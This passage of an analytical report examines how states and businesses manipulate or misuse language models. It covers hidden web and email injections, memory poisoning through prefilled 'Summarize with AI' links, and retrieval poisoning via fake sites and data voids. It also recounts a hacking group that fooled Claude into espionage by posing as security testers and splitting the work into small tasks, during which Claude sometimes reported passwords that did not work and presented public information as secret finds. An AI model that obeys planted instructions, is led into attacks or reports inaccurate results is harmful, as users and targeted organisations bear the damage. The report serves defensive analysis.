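Security companies have also found injections that look more like ordinary crime. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler discovered websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Criminals are also developing tools for such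 attacks (Underhill, 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*). These findings show that criminals are interested in prompt injection, but not how much money anyone has lost.

### Stored memory

An instruction that gets into an assistant's saved notes can affect its answers for weeks. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to exploit this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button is a link that opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt. The prompt contains the summary request the user expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company in later recommendations.

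In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including a security vendor, in fields such as health, finance and law. Every case involved a real business, and the researchers traced the practice to free tools that promise to help websites get cited by AI. They did not measure how often the prompts worked. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

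The method gets around the common defence of treating web pages with more suspicion than the user's own messages. When the user clicks the button, the planted text is sent as the user's message.

Microsoft also describes a hypothetical assistant that has been told to treat one news outlet as the most reliable. It then draws its daily news summaries from that outlet alone, while the user believes they are balanced. A state broadcaster could put the same button under its articles and, with little effort, gain a lasting advantage with the readers who clicked, without influencing any model's training. But all the cases Microsoft found were commercial.

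### Cases tied to states

None of these three field studies links an injection to a government. Google names no state, Microsoft found only businesses behind the injections, and Khodayari and colleagues list no government among the people or purposes behind the 15,387 injections they studied. The criminal cases that Zscaler and Barracuda found involve money and fraud.

Microsoft's attribution is fairly strong because the prompts promote the companies that published them. Most other injections are anonymous. A hidden line telling an agent to delete files could come from a bored programmer or an intelligence service, and a reader could not tell which from the wording.

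The studies were also poorly suited to finding state operations. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss injections that are not in English or that a site shows only to chosen AI agents. Neither their search nor Google's covered private mailboxes, which a government seeking one ministry's files would be more likely to target. Microsoft did examine email traffic, but only for links that open an assistant with a request filled in. The lack of known cases is therefore good evidence that states are not covering the public web with crude English injections, but weak evidence against more selective operations.

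Military writers sometimes treat state attacks on AI systems as imminent. In *When AI Turns Against the Machine*, Pleasants (2026) argues that Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit that caused power cuts in Ukraine, has shown a method that would work equally well against AI. He gives no example of Sandworm attacking a model, and he describes Chinese research on such attacks only as "plausibly underway". He also concentrates on techniques other than prompt injection, including poisoning training data and stealing models. AI companies report state hackers using models as tools, but in those cases the hacker gives the model its instructions openly.

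### Propaganda and forged orders

An injection is closer to a forged order than to propaganda, because it does not have to change anyone's beliefs. Suppose a forger sends a fuel depot an order to move its stocks. The order works if the depot's commander accepts that it came from headquarters, even if the commander's view of the war stays the same. Armies guard against this with signatures, code words and fixed channels, and a suspicious commander can telephone headquarters to check. A model receives the genuine instructions and the forged ones in the same input, and it can check with the user only if its designers have provided a way.

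Failed attempts also do less to hurt an attacker's later chances when the target is a model. Staff at a depot that had received nine clumsy forgeries would examine the tenth closely, but a model normally starts each session with no record of earlier attempts. Unless the company running it watches for repeated attacks, nine failures do not make the model more likely to reject the tenth attempt. The success rates after 100 or 200 attempts are therefore more relevant to a determined state than the rate for a single attempt.

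An injection can be aimed much more narrowly than propaganda on the web. One sent by email can reach a single person's assistant and refer to that person's files and meetings. Few other people would see it, so it would be harder for outsiders to discover and would cause less spillover than a seeded web page, which may also reach the publisher's own citizens and allies.

The effect of a prompt injection usually ends with the session, unless the assistant has stored the instruction or taken an irreversible action. This could be an advantage for a military operation, since the attacker can choose the day. It can also be easier to tell whether the attack worked. In 1943 the British had to decode German messages to learn whether the Germans had believed their false letter, but someone who tells an agent to forward a document knows the attack worked when the document arrives.

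### Defences

Developers teach models to resist injections by attacking them during training. OpenAI did this for the agent in its Atlas browser after its own tests found a new class of attack. Such training lowers the success rate of attacks, but it changes only the model's tendencies, so it cannot guarantee that the next attack will fail.

Other defences work on the text before or after the model reads it. Microsoft separates the user's instructions from outside content and filters out known patterns, though such filters miss new wording. Developers can also keep a page's structure when they pass it to a model, since the models that Khodayari and colleagues tested were easiest to fool with plain text. Microsoft lets users of its Copilot assistant view its saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. It also advises security teams to search email and chat logs for suspicious links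 to AI assistants.

Companies can also assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI now views injection the same way as attempts to trick human employees. Banks require a second signature on large payments because clerks won't catch every fraud. Companies could likewise require a person's approval before an agent that reads email from strangers sends files or money. This protects the user even when an injection succeeds, but the agent saves less time, and a person who has to approve fifty routine actions a day may stop reading them.

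## AI companies' reports of state-linked misuse

Researchers who find a hidden instruction on a web page can rarely tell who wrote it. AI companies know more about people who use their models through an account, because they can see what those people type. Since February 2024, OpenAI has published reports on banned accounts, including many it links to Russia, China and Iran. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have published similar reports. In these cases, the users are not manipulating the model but using it as a tool against others.

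### How companies find and attribute cases

An AI company may notice an influence operation while the operators are still choosing targets and drafting material, whereas a social network usually notices it once posts are circulating. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company uses its systems to look for signs of this preparation but can't observe the operation directly once it goes live. Its investigators then depend on web searches, data from other companies and public reporting.

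Tips from outside the company sometimes prompt an investigation. One from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries, led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user who was running daily propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an inquiry, prompted by a lead from Meta, into an operation nicknamed "No Bell" that placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites.

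The investigators then try to work out who is behind an account. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, so users there use VPNs to disguise their location. Many still write their prompts in their own language and work local office hours. These clues suggest a country but are fairly easy to fake.

Users provide better evidence when they reveal details of their jobs, and many ask the model to polish internal documents. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese users who made such requests while also writing posts against American data centres. OpenAI judged that they were probably a social media team at a private company working for provincial governments. In another case, an operator campaigning against the Muslim Brotherhood gave Claude a file of standing instructions that named senior United Arab Emirates officials as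 the work's intended recipients. Anthropic linked the operation to the UAE government with high confidence.

Investigators also search the web for the exact text a model produced. A match connects the account to whoever posted the text, though investigators don't always know how the text got from one to the other. Outsiders can check the public posts, but the companies publish only short excerpts from the conversations, so readers have to take much of the attribution on trust.

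Google and Microsoft also track hacking groups across email, operating systems and cloud services, so they can start with a known group and look for its use of AI. Google's threat intelligence team used this approach in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) and found government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries using its Gemini chatbot. Microsoft and OpenAI had worked together in a similar way in February 2024 to identify accounts belonging to five hacking groups tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. This approach gives firmer attribution when the match is right, but it will tend to miss groups that nobody has catalogued.

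### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he became an investigator at OpenAI. Its six categories describe how far material spreads from where the operators first posted it.

| Category | How far the material spreads | Example from the 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Chinese posts against American data centres |
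| Two | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising firm |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute and Rybar campaigns |
| Four | Mainstream media | The radio station in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Prominent people pass it on | A fake Latin American research centre |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call to violence | None |

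Categories One to Five record exposure, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff would call a measure of performance. An operation can reach Category Four without changing anyone's mind. DiResta (2026) writes more generally in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but their effect on public opinion remains in question.

The categories also do not correspond to audience size. OpenAI put "No Bell" at the low end of Category Four because African news sites had published its articles, although most of its Facebook pages had almost no followers. It put Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, in Category Three.

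### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, that were promoting the "International Burke Institute". The institute's website dates from February 2025, gives an address in Israel and has listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the site were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong authors. The site credited an article on migration to an Australian food scientist whose name resembles that of one of the article's real authors. The site also ranks countries on a "sovereignty index" that presents Russia favourably.

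The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that at least three of the listed experts were current or former experts on the Council's staff, and that none of them had heard of the institute.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write short posts that linked to the site. These posts then appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. The operators did not use ChatGPT to write the articles or the country reports. They wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for English, and told the model to hide any sign that the author was Russian. One of them also produced German posts criticising Ukraine for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), and another made logos for a dozen such channels.

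Typical posts got few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three. It considered the institution the operators had built more important than the audience they had reached so far, because they could reuse the institution.

The website's wording supports the Russian attribution. One article calls Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after the colours of its three parties, and "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Machine translation would explain the phrase, which an English or German author would be unlikely to use. This is good evidence that a Slavic speaker wrote the original, but it doesn't connect the site to the Russian government, and OpenAI names no agency. A few real people in Israel seem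 to have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### Rybar

Rybar is a Russian network best known for its Telegram channel about the war in Ukraine. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning accounts used to write and translate posts for the network in Russian, English and Spanish. The link to Rybar is fairly strong, because Rybar's own channels and website published the text. The main user also generated batches of English comments that appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to the network. OpenAI could not find out how the comments got there.

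The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including networks of social media accounts and paid articles in French-language media. Other prompts concerned election interference in Africa and a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these plans, and a sales pitch is weak evidence that anyone bought the service. The pitch does suggest that Rybar was looking for paying clients, so an operation that serves Russian interests may also be a business.

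In one case, a user asked a model for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since the same model wrote all of them, OpenAI concludes that the account's following probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed, but the gap in views is very large.

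### Chinese police and a Japanese politician

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents, accusations of far-right sympathies, and posts stirring up anger about American tariffs. The model refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

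OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag and cartoons on several websites, but hardly anyone had looked at them. None of the YouTube videos had more than four views.

The user had also asked for help editing other reports on what the police called "cyber special operations". One described 300 operators in a single province. Another recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 per cent, had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

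Officials who report on their own work have reasons to exaggerate, and OpenAI could not confirm everything the user described, but some details matched outside evidence. The user described spreading a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such material was circulating. The user also described a website that OpenAI had already linked to Spamouflage, a network that Meta attributes to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

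OpenAI gave these operations no Breakout rating. The scale would suit many of them badly, because they often aimed to silence one person and could succeed with an audience of a few neighbours. According to the user, operators filed thousands of false complaints against one critic's account, and officers put up hostile posters near the homes of another critic's relatives.

### Iranian institutions and "cognitive warfare"

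Anthropic banned three accounts whose users planned propaganda for Iranian state institutions. The users described their programme as "soft war" or "cognitive warfare". One account served the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of the culture ministry. Another belonged to what the users called a cognitive warfare command room in a Mashhad seminary. The third served a body that monitors culture for the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

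The users had Claude write operating manuals, campaign plans, fictional personas and lists of targets. They also had it turn government bulletins into posts in six languages that seemed to come from foreign writers or ordinary citizens. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, they attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including RAND. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three after finding some of the material on channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

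The attribution is more specific than in the Burke or Rybar cases. The users named their institutions, locations and jobs in conversation, their documents had official footers, and public sources confirmed several people's roles. Their idea of cognitive warfare was close to NATO's and China's, in that they used a language model for office work and targeted human minds.

### Operations that reached the news

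None of the influence operations that OpenAI reported in May 2024 scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Two cases from October 2026 make it harder to defend the conclusion, reasonable in 2024, that AI had not made such campaigns effective.

In the Russian operation, operators invented a woman called Mia Clark and presented her as the head of the Social Research Center, a supposed research body in Latin America. They hired local people to do real research, apparently without telling them who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In May, during protests in Bolivia, a supposed water company employee claimed in a fake recording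 that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial.

OpenAI rated this operation Category Five, its highest rating so far. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) links the rating to the fact-checks and official denials that the false stories provoked. The denials show that officials took the stories seriously, but not how many Bolivians believed them.

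OpenAI did not attribute the work to a Russian agency, but noted that the operators asked about Politology, a successor to the influence arm of the Wagner mercenary group, far more than about any other Russian organisation. Those questions are weak evidence that the operators belonged to Politology. But Anthropic separately linked the radio operation in the Central African Republic to Politology, and says that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have controlled it since late 2023.

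OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Iranian case "Bogus Bylines". The operators posed as seven fictional journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches. OpenAI rated the operation Category Four, although it attracted few comments or shares. The company thought it resembled the work of a commercial contractor.

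In both cases, AI helped with parts of an old method. People still had to hire researchers in Latin America or persuade an editor to accept an article, and those steps account for much of the operations' reach.

### State hackers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Morris reports in *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* that several of them suffered confirmed breaches.

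The operators chose the targets and built software that gave Claude one small task at a time, such as scanning a network or trying a stolen password. They told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences, so each task looked legitimate. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people approved the important steps. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

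Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic as having "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic published little of its evidence, and outside researchers complained that it gave them no technical traces to compare with other break-ins. In September 2026 the company described the same case more cautiously, as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

The attribution is easier to follow in a Russian case from that later report. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents checked whether security products recognised the operator's malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. The operator stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and reached targets through hotel guest Wi-Fi. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reports on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name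 for a group that Western governments tie to Russian foreign intelligence. Microsoft had described the hotel method two months earlier, so outsiders can compare the two companies' accounts.

### Writer, hacker's assistant or target

The table counts cases in the reports OpenAI published in February, June, August and October 2026 and those Anthropic published in November 2025 and September 2026. It includes a case if the company tied the operation to a government or traced it to a country whose interests the operation served.

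| Role of the model | Number of cases | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of propaganda | 12 | OpenAI: Burke Institute, Rybar, "No Bell", Chinese police, Chinese posts on data centres, Chinese posts on tariffs, the fake Latin American research centre, "Bogus Bylines". Anthropic: Central African radio, Russian state media, Iranian institutions, United Arab Emirates |
| Hacker's assistant | At least 2 | Anthropic: GTG-1002 and the Russian espionage case |
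| Target of manipulation by planted text | 0 | |

The company pointed to a government or state institution as the operator or client in only six of the 12 propaganda cases. In the other six, it named only a country or a network. The count excludes scams, commercial operations without a known government client, and the use of models to monitor dissidents, which Anthropic treats as surveillance.

The label "writer" is also slightly misleading. The Chinese police official mainly had ChatGPT edit reports. The operator at the Central African radio station had Claude draw up employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also had it score the staff's articles to decide whom to dismiss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already observed that operators were adding AI to their existing workflows instead of designing new ones around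 it.

Of the reported misuse, copying comes closest to an attack on a model itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The accused are companies rather than governments, and they wanted Claude's abilities, so they had no reason to make it give false answers. GTG-1002 deceived Claude about the purpose of its tasks, but it did so as a user, to get the model to do work for it.

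The zero in the table is weak evidence that states don't try to manipulate language models. These investigations begin with accounts that break the company's rules, but someone can seed the web with propaganda or hide an instruction in an email without an account. OpenAI could search its records for answers to other users in which ChatGPT cited the Burke Institute's website, but it doesn't mention such a search in its report on the institute.

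### What the companies miss or leave out

Each company sees only the activity on its own service, and operators often use several. The user behind "No Bell" worked with both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Chinese police reports described experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, where no provider can read the prompts. With these models available, ChatGPT's refusal to plan the campaign against Takaichi did little to hinder the police.

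The published cases probably overrepresent careless operators, because someone who pastes staff reports into an American chatbot is easier to identify than someone who uses a local model for everything sensitive.

Companies also publish only part of what they find. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are among the most notable and novel and "aren't typical misuse". Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, but it has described only a few operations in detail. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, including scams and other crime as well as state-linked work. Neither number shows how common state misuse is, since nobody knows how many operators the companies missed. A rise in published cases could come from more misuse, better detection or a larger team of investigators.

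Some omissions from company reports make a case harder to check or correct. OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the Iranian articles, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers, so the outlets' readers cannot learn from its report which articles came from invented journalists.

The companies also have interests of their own. OpenAI devoted its June 2026 report to two Chinese campaigns that it rated Category One, the lowest on the scale. One criticised the data centres that AI companies depend on, and accounts connected to the other spread false claims that ChatGPT's user data had been stolen. OpenAI acknowledges that the campaigns did not appear to have shifted public opinion and that the first exploited existing concerns about electricity prices. The campaigns' reach alone does not explain why OpenAI gave them a whole report, though the evidence that the accounts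 were fake may be sound.

### American plans

None of the 14 cases involves the American government, although parts of it want to use language models for influence. In August 2025 The Intercept reported on a document from US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's special forces, that listed technology the command hoped to acquire over the next five to seven years. It wanted AI agents that could follow online debate, respond to it, "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments". It also wanted simulations of whole societies on which planners could test their messages.

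A wish list does not show that anyone has built these systems. RAND found that the Pentagon had no department-wide plan for using generative AI in influence activities, which suggests that the military was still at an early stage in July 2025.

Company threat reports might not reveal such work even if it were under way. The military could run a downloadable model on its own network, or buy a service under a contract that permits the use. Investigators would not see a suspicious account in either case. A company might also be reluctant to expose an important customer.

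The companies' reports also cover operations connected to countries that are not US adversaries. Anthropic exposed the operation linked to the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, and OpenAI's cases from May 2024 included one from Israel. In an earlier case from social media, Meta reported in November 2022 that it had removed a network of fake accounts, which it linked to people associated with the US military. Meta could see those accounts because the operators had to post on its platforms to reach their audience, although they could have written the posts anywhere.

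## What military framing adds to civilian threat models and what it distorts

Most people who defend language models against manipulation are civilians, such as engineers at AI companies, security staff in ministries and election officials. They start with a system and the ways an attacker could get into it, while planners who follow military doctrine start with the decision an opponent wants to change. Both methods can describe the same false story, but they lead defenders to look in different places.

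### Four civilian frameworks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's technical standards agency. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks by the system property the attacker wants to violate (availability, integrity or privacy), what the attacker can reach, and how much the attacker knows about how the system learns. For generative models, it covers supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents. It also gives defences for each class and assesses their limits.

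MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies and defences. MITRE (2026) reports that a recent project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project also produced guidance for rehearsing attacks, including prompt injection. Another team at MITRE (2026) used the catalogue to study OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. The team matched attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and looked for chokepoints, which are steps that attackers depend on and that defenders might therefore block.

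The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation, ranks ten risks for applications built on language models. Its 2025 list puts prompt injection first and data and model poisoning fourth. Misinformation comes ninth, but that entry mainly concerns false statements a model makes up on its own. DISARM is the only one of the four frameworks designed for influence campaigns. It catalogues what the campaigns' operators do, from choosing an audience to measuring results, and how defenders can respond.

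### A false report before an election

Suppose that 200,000 people in the border districts of a small country speak a language with one weekly newspaper and one radio station. Twelve days before a parliamentary election, six websites in that language falsely report that the country's border guards fired on a minibus and killed three pensioners. The election commission's voter chatbot searches the web, and by evening it is summarising the six pages for anyone who asks in that language about the shooting.

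An official trained in deception planning would work backwards from the objective. If the aim is to keep minority voters at home, the audience is the voters, and the desired behaviour is staying away from polling stations near the border. If the aim is to make the government withdraw its guards, the audience is the interior minister, and the voters' anger is a way to pressure the minister. The timing suggests the first aim, so the official would start there.

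The official then looks for conduits and finds the story in a Telegram group and on a radio phone-in, where one caller cited the chatbot as confirmation. To assess the operation, the official checks whether voters have come across the story, whether they believe it, and whether they still plan to vote. Calls to the commission's helpline give some early evidence. After the election, the official can compare turnout with turnout in similar districts. In the meantime, the commission could ask a trusted local figure to announce on the radio that every polling station will open with observers present.

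A security engineer at the commission would start with the asset, which is the accuracy of the chatbot's answers about the election. In NIST's terms, the attack is an integrity violation, because the chatbot still runs but gives wrong answers. The engineer would then look for the entry point. The story is newer than the model's training data and the chatbot has no access to email, so retrieval is the remaining route. The attacker needed no password or inside knowledge, only six pages on a subject the search tool could find nothing else about. If the story had arrived by another route, the engineer would need different controls and tests.

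| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Possible control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Ability to publish pages that the search tool returns | Publish a statement in the minority language; have the chatbot warn when it can't confirm a report | Ask 40 versions of the question ten times each, before and after the change |
| Connected mailbox | An email address to write to | Require a person's approval before the chatbot acts on a message | Send emails with planted instructions and count how many it follows |
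| Training data | Ability to publish pages before the developer collects the data | Switch models, or add a correction to the standing instructions | Ask the same questions with web search switched off |

The engineer could make and test the retrieval changes within a day or two. They would work just as well if the story had begun as a blogger's honest mistake that five other sites copied.

### What the doctrinal analysis adds

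The chatbot could pass all the engineer's tests and turnout in the border districts could still collapse, because voters had also heard the story on the radio. The official's analysis includes those voters, and it also helps the engineer choose better questions for testing the chatbot. An engineer who knew only the false claim would ask whether guards had shot at a minibus. Someone who suspected an attempt to reduce turnout would also ask whether it was safe to vote in a particular village, and the chatbot might still bring up the shooting in its answer.

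Real campaigns use several channels in sequence. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes the usual pattern of Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation. A fake witness, often in an AI-generated video, tells a story that is hard to check. Small blogs and Telegram channels repeat it in several languages, which obscures its Russian origin by the time less careful Western outlets pick it up. A chatbot that finds the story on several sites may present it as a neutral summary. The evidence for this last step is thinner. The article notes that DeepSeek quoted an outlet known for carrying such stories, but this does not show that the chatbot repeated one.

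Doctrine also encourages defenders to consider attacks that take years to prepare. Hershkovitz warns of dormant poisoning, in which a manipulation stays inactive until a crisis or a chosen trigger. A slower version needs no backdoor. For example, one of the six websites could have published accurate football results for two years to gain the trust of search engines and readers before it reported the shooting. Any earlier test of the site's accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

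DISARM already covers much of this, including audiences, multiple channels and the measurement of effects, so doctrine adds less to it than to the other three frameworks. Military experience may still help in testing people. Hershkovitz recommends war games that examine how analysts and decision makers behave when AI output is plausible but unreliable. The commission could run a small exercise like this with its helpline staff before the next election.

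Measuring an influence operation's effect on behaviour is harder than doctrine suggests. Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* that militaries will never be able to measure precisely how they have changed an enemy commander's decisions. Some analysts have proposed tracking how much longer the enemy takes to decide, or how many more mistakes it makes. Livieratos replies that even an observer inside the enemy's headquarters could not separate the operation's effect from everything else in a battle. *Rethinking Cognition in Cognitive Warfare* likewise warns that a campaign may coincide with a change in opinion or behaviour without having caused it.

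The commission has some advantages over Livieratos's military planner. It can put the same question to its chatbot hundreds of times, with and without the six pages, and measure the difference they make. It could also send its correction to a randomly chosen half of the border villages first and compare turnout. This would measure the effect of the correction rather than the lie, but the commission would learn whether the correction was worth repeating. Making the other half wait would be hard to justify during a real election, so this experiment may suit a rehearsal better.

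### Presuming an attacker

Military deception is deliberate by definition, so anyone who analyses a false story in those terms has already assumed a deceiver. The analyst will then nearly always find a motive, because almost any false story benefits somebody. In the election case, the official could have inferred the same plausible objective even if the story had come from a careless blogger.

The Latvian study strongly supports this criticism, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attributed the differences between languages mainly to how AI assistants retrieve sources. Blocking every Pravda site would have removed only 1 per cent of the hostile citations, so the companies could have reported complete success against the network while voters still saw almost as many hostile sources.

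Many of those citations may not be information manipulation as Hanhijärvi defines it. Her definition requires a coordinated campaign, false or consciously distorted information, and a political intention to cause harm, so a correct election date from a state news agency does not qualify.

Some attackers are real, however. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under US, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. The agency's "Project 2026" called for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to shape how people and chatbots understand politics. This is better evidence of intent than the layout of the Pravda sites because it comes from the operators' own documents. But it is still a contractor's plan and doesn't show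 that any chatbot's answers changed.

The Cipher Brief notes that the Harvard audit, which found little support for the grooming theory, took place fourteen months before the leak became public. This is a good reason to repeat the audit, but it does not change what the earlier answers showed.

Whether there is an attacker matters most after the defence is in place. If the commission blocks the six sites, a blogger who made a mistake may apologise, but a paid operator can open six more under new names. An engineer who assumes the pages were an accident might not check for new ones. The commission can therefore fix retrieval before it knows who is responsible, as long as it keeps looking for new copies.

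### Commercial manipulation of AI answers

Businesses also try to influence what chatbots say, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). The name comes from search engine optimisation, which means getting pages to rank well in search results. Much of the work is ordinary marketing, such as writing clear product pages, but some of it closely resembles propaganda seeding.

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed in its consumer rights programme in March 2026 that fake articles can lead chatbots to recommend a product that doesn't exist. An industry insider made up a wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and a "black hole-level" battery. According to the China Media Project (2026), which studies Chinese media, he used software sold openly on a Chinese shopping site to produce reviews by fictional customers and endorsements by fictional experts. Caixin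 Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that the software generated just over ten fake articles. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband, and three days later several were. According to the Cipher Brief, some kept recommending it for a day after the programme exposed the fraud.

The demonstration was easy in one respect, because nobody else had written about the Apollo-9. CCTV's insider had created this data void himself. A false claim about an established brand of watch would have had to compete with thousands of genuine reviews.

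Three-month subscriptions to such services cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in the past year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. A seller said that every business poisons AI while hoping its competitors won't. A propagandist could presumably buy the same service, since the method works for false news reports as well as false reviews.

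A ministry that studied only foreign propaganda would overlook much of the manipulation of language models. When Microsoft looked for buttons that plant instructions in an assistant's memory, every case it found came from a business. Companies that sell such manipulation may also be a good source of evidence about what works, since their clients can see whether a chatbot recommends their products and stop paying if it does not.

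Sometimes the client is a government. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that published more than 100 articles in its first month. Piro, an American advertising firm, runs the site for the Israeli government's advertising agency. The headlines are the kind of questions people ask chatbots, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?", and the site has an llms.txt file to help language models read it. 404 Media ran three of the articles through a detection tool, which classified the main text of all three as AI-written.

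Piro advertises a service for changing how chatbots describe a client. Its sales page uses the phrase "two audiences in one sentence" for the engine that recommends a product and the person who believes the recommendation. This describes the model's role in passing a message to people more clearly than most military manuals do. One invoice for the Israeli project was for $900,000 and covered research, writing, production, distribution and evaluation. 404 Media gives good evidence of what the site is for, but reports no chatbot answer that used it.

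Blocking the Pravda network and the state media of America's adversaries would not affect the Hanover Institute. The site is not covert in the usual sense, since it has registered as a foreign agent with the US Justice Department and carries a disclosure on every page. A person who opens the site can find out who is behind it, but a chatbot may use an article and leave the disclosure out. Whatever one thinks of Israel's case, requiring chatbots to pass on such disclosures would be more useful here than blocking a list of adversaries.

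The Cipher Brief treats the wristband and Storm-1516 as two uses of one method, which answers the charge that military analysts overlook commerce. It argues that companies need a national security mandate to deal with Storm-1516. Search engines fought mass spam because it annoyed billions of users and threatened their business, but propaganda in an obscure data void annoys almost nobody. A company might accept the 5 per cent of false answers in the Harvard audit, even though those errors could be concentrated exactly where a foreign state wants influence.

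This argument about incentives is serious and probably applies to the small-language community in the election case, where a chatbot company has few customers to lose. But the remedy doesn't have to be military. An electoral or consumer regulator could require companies to test their chatbots in small languages and publish the results. The article also calls the training, retrieval and ranking of AI systems part of the "battlespace". This suggests that an enemy is present wherever these systems go wrong, but in many cases the cause will be someone trying to sell a product, such as watches.

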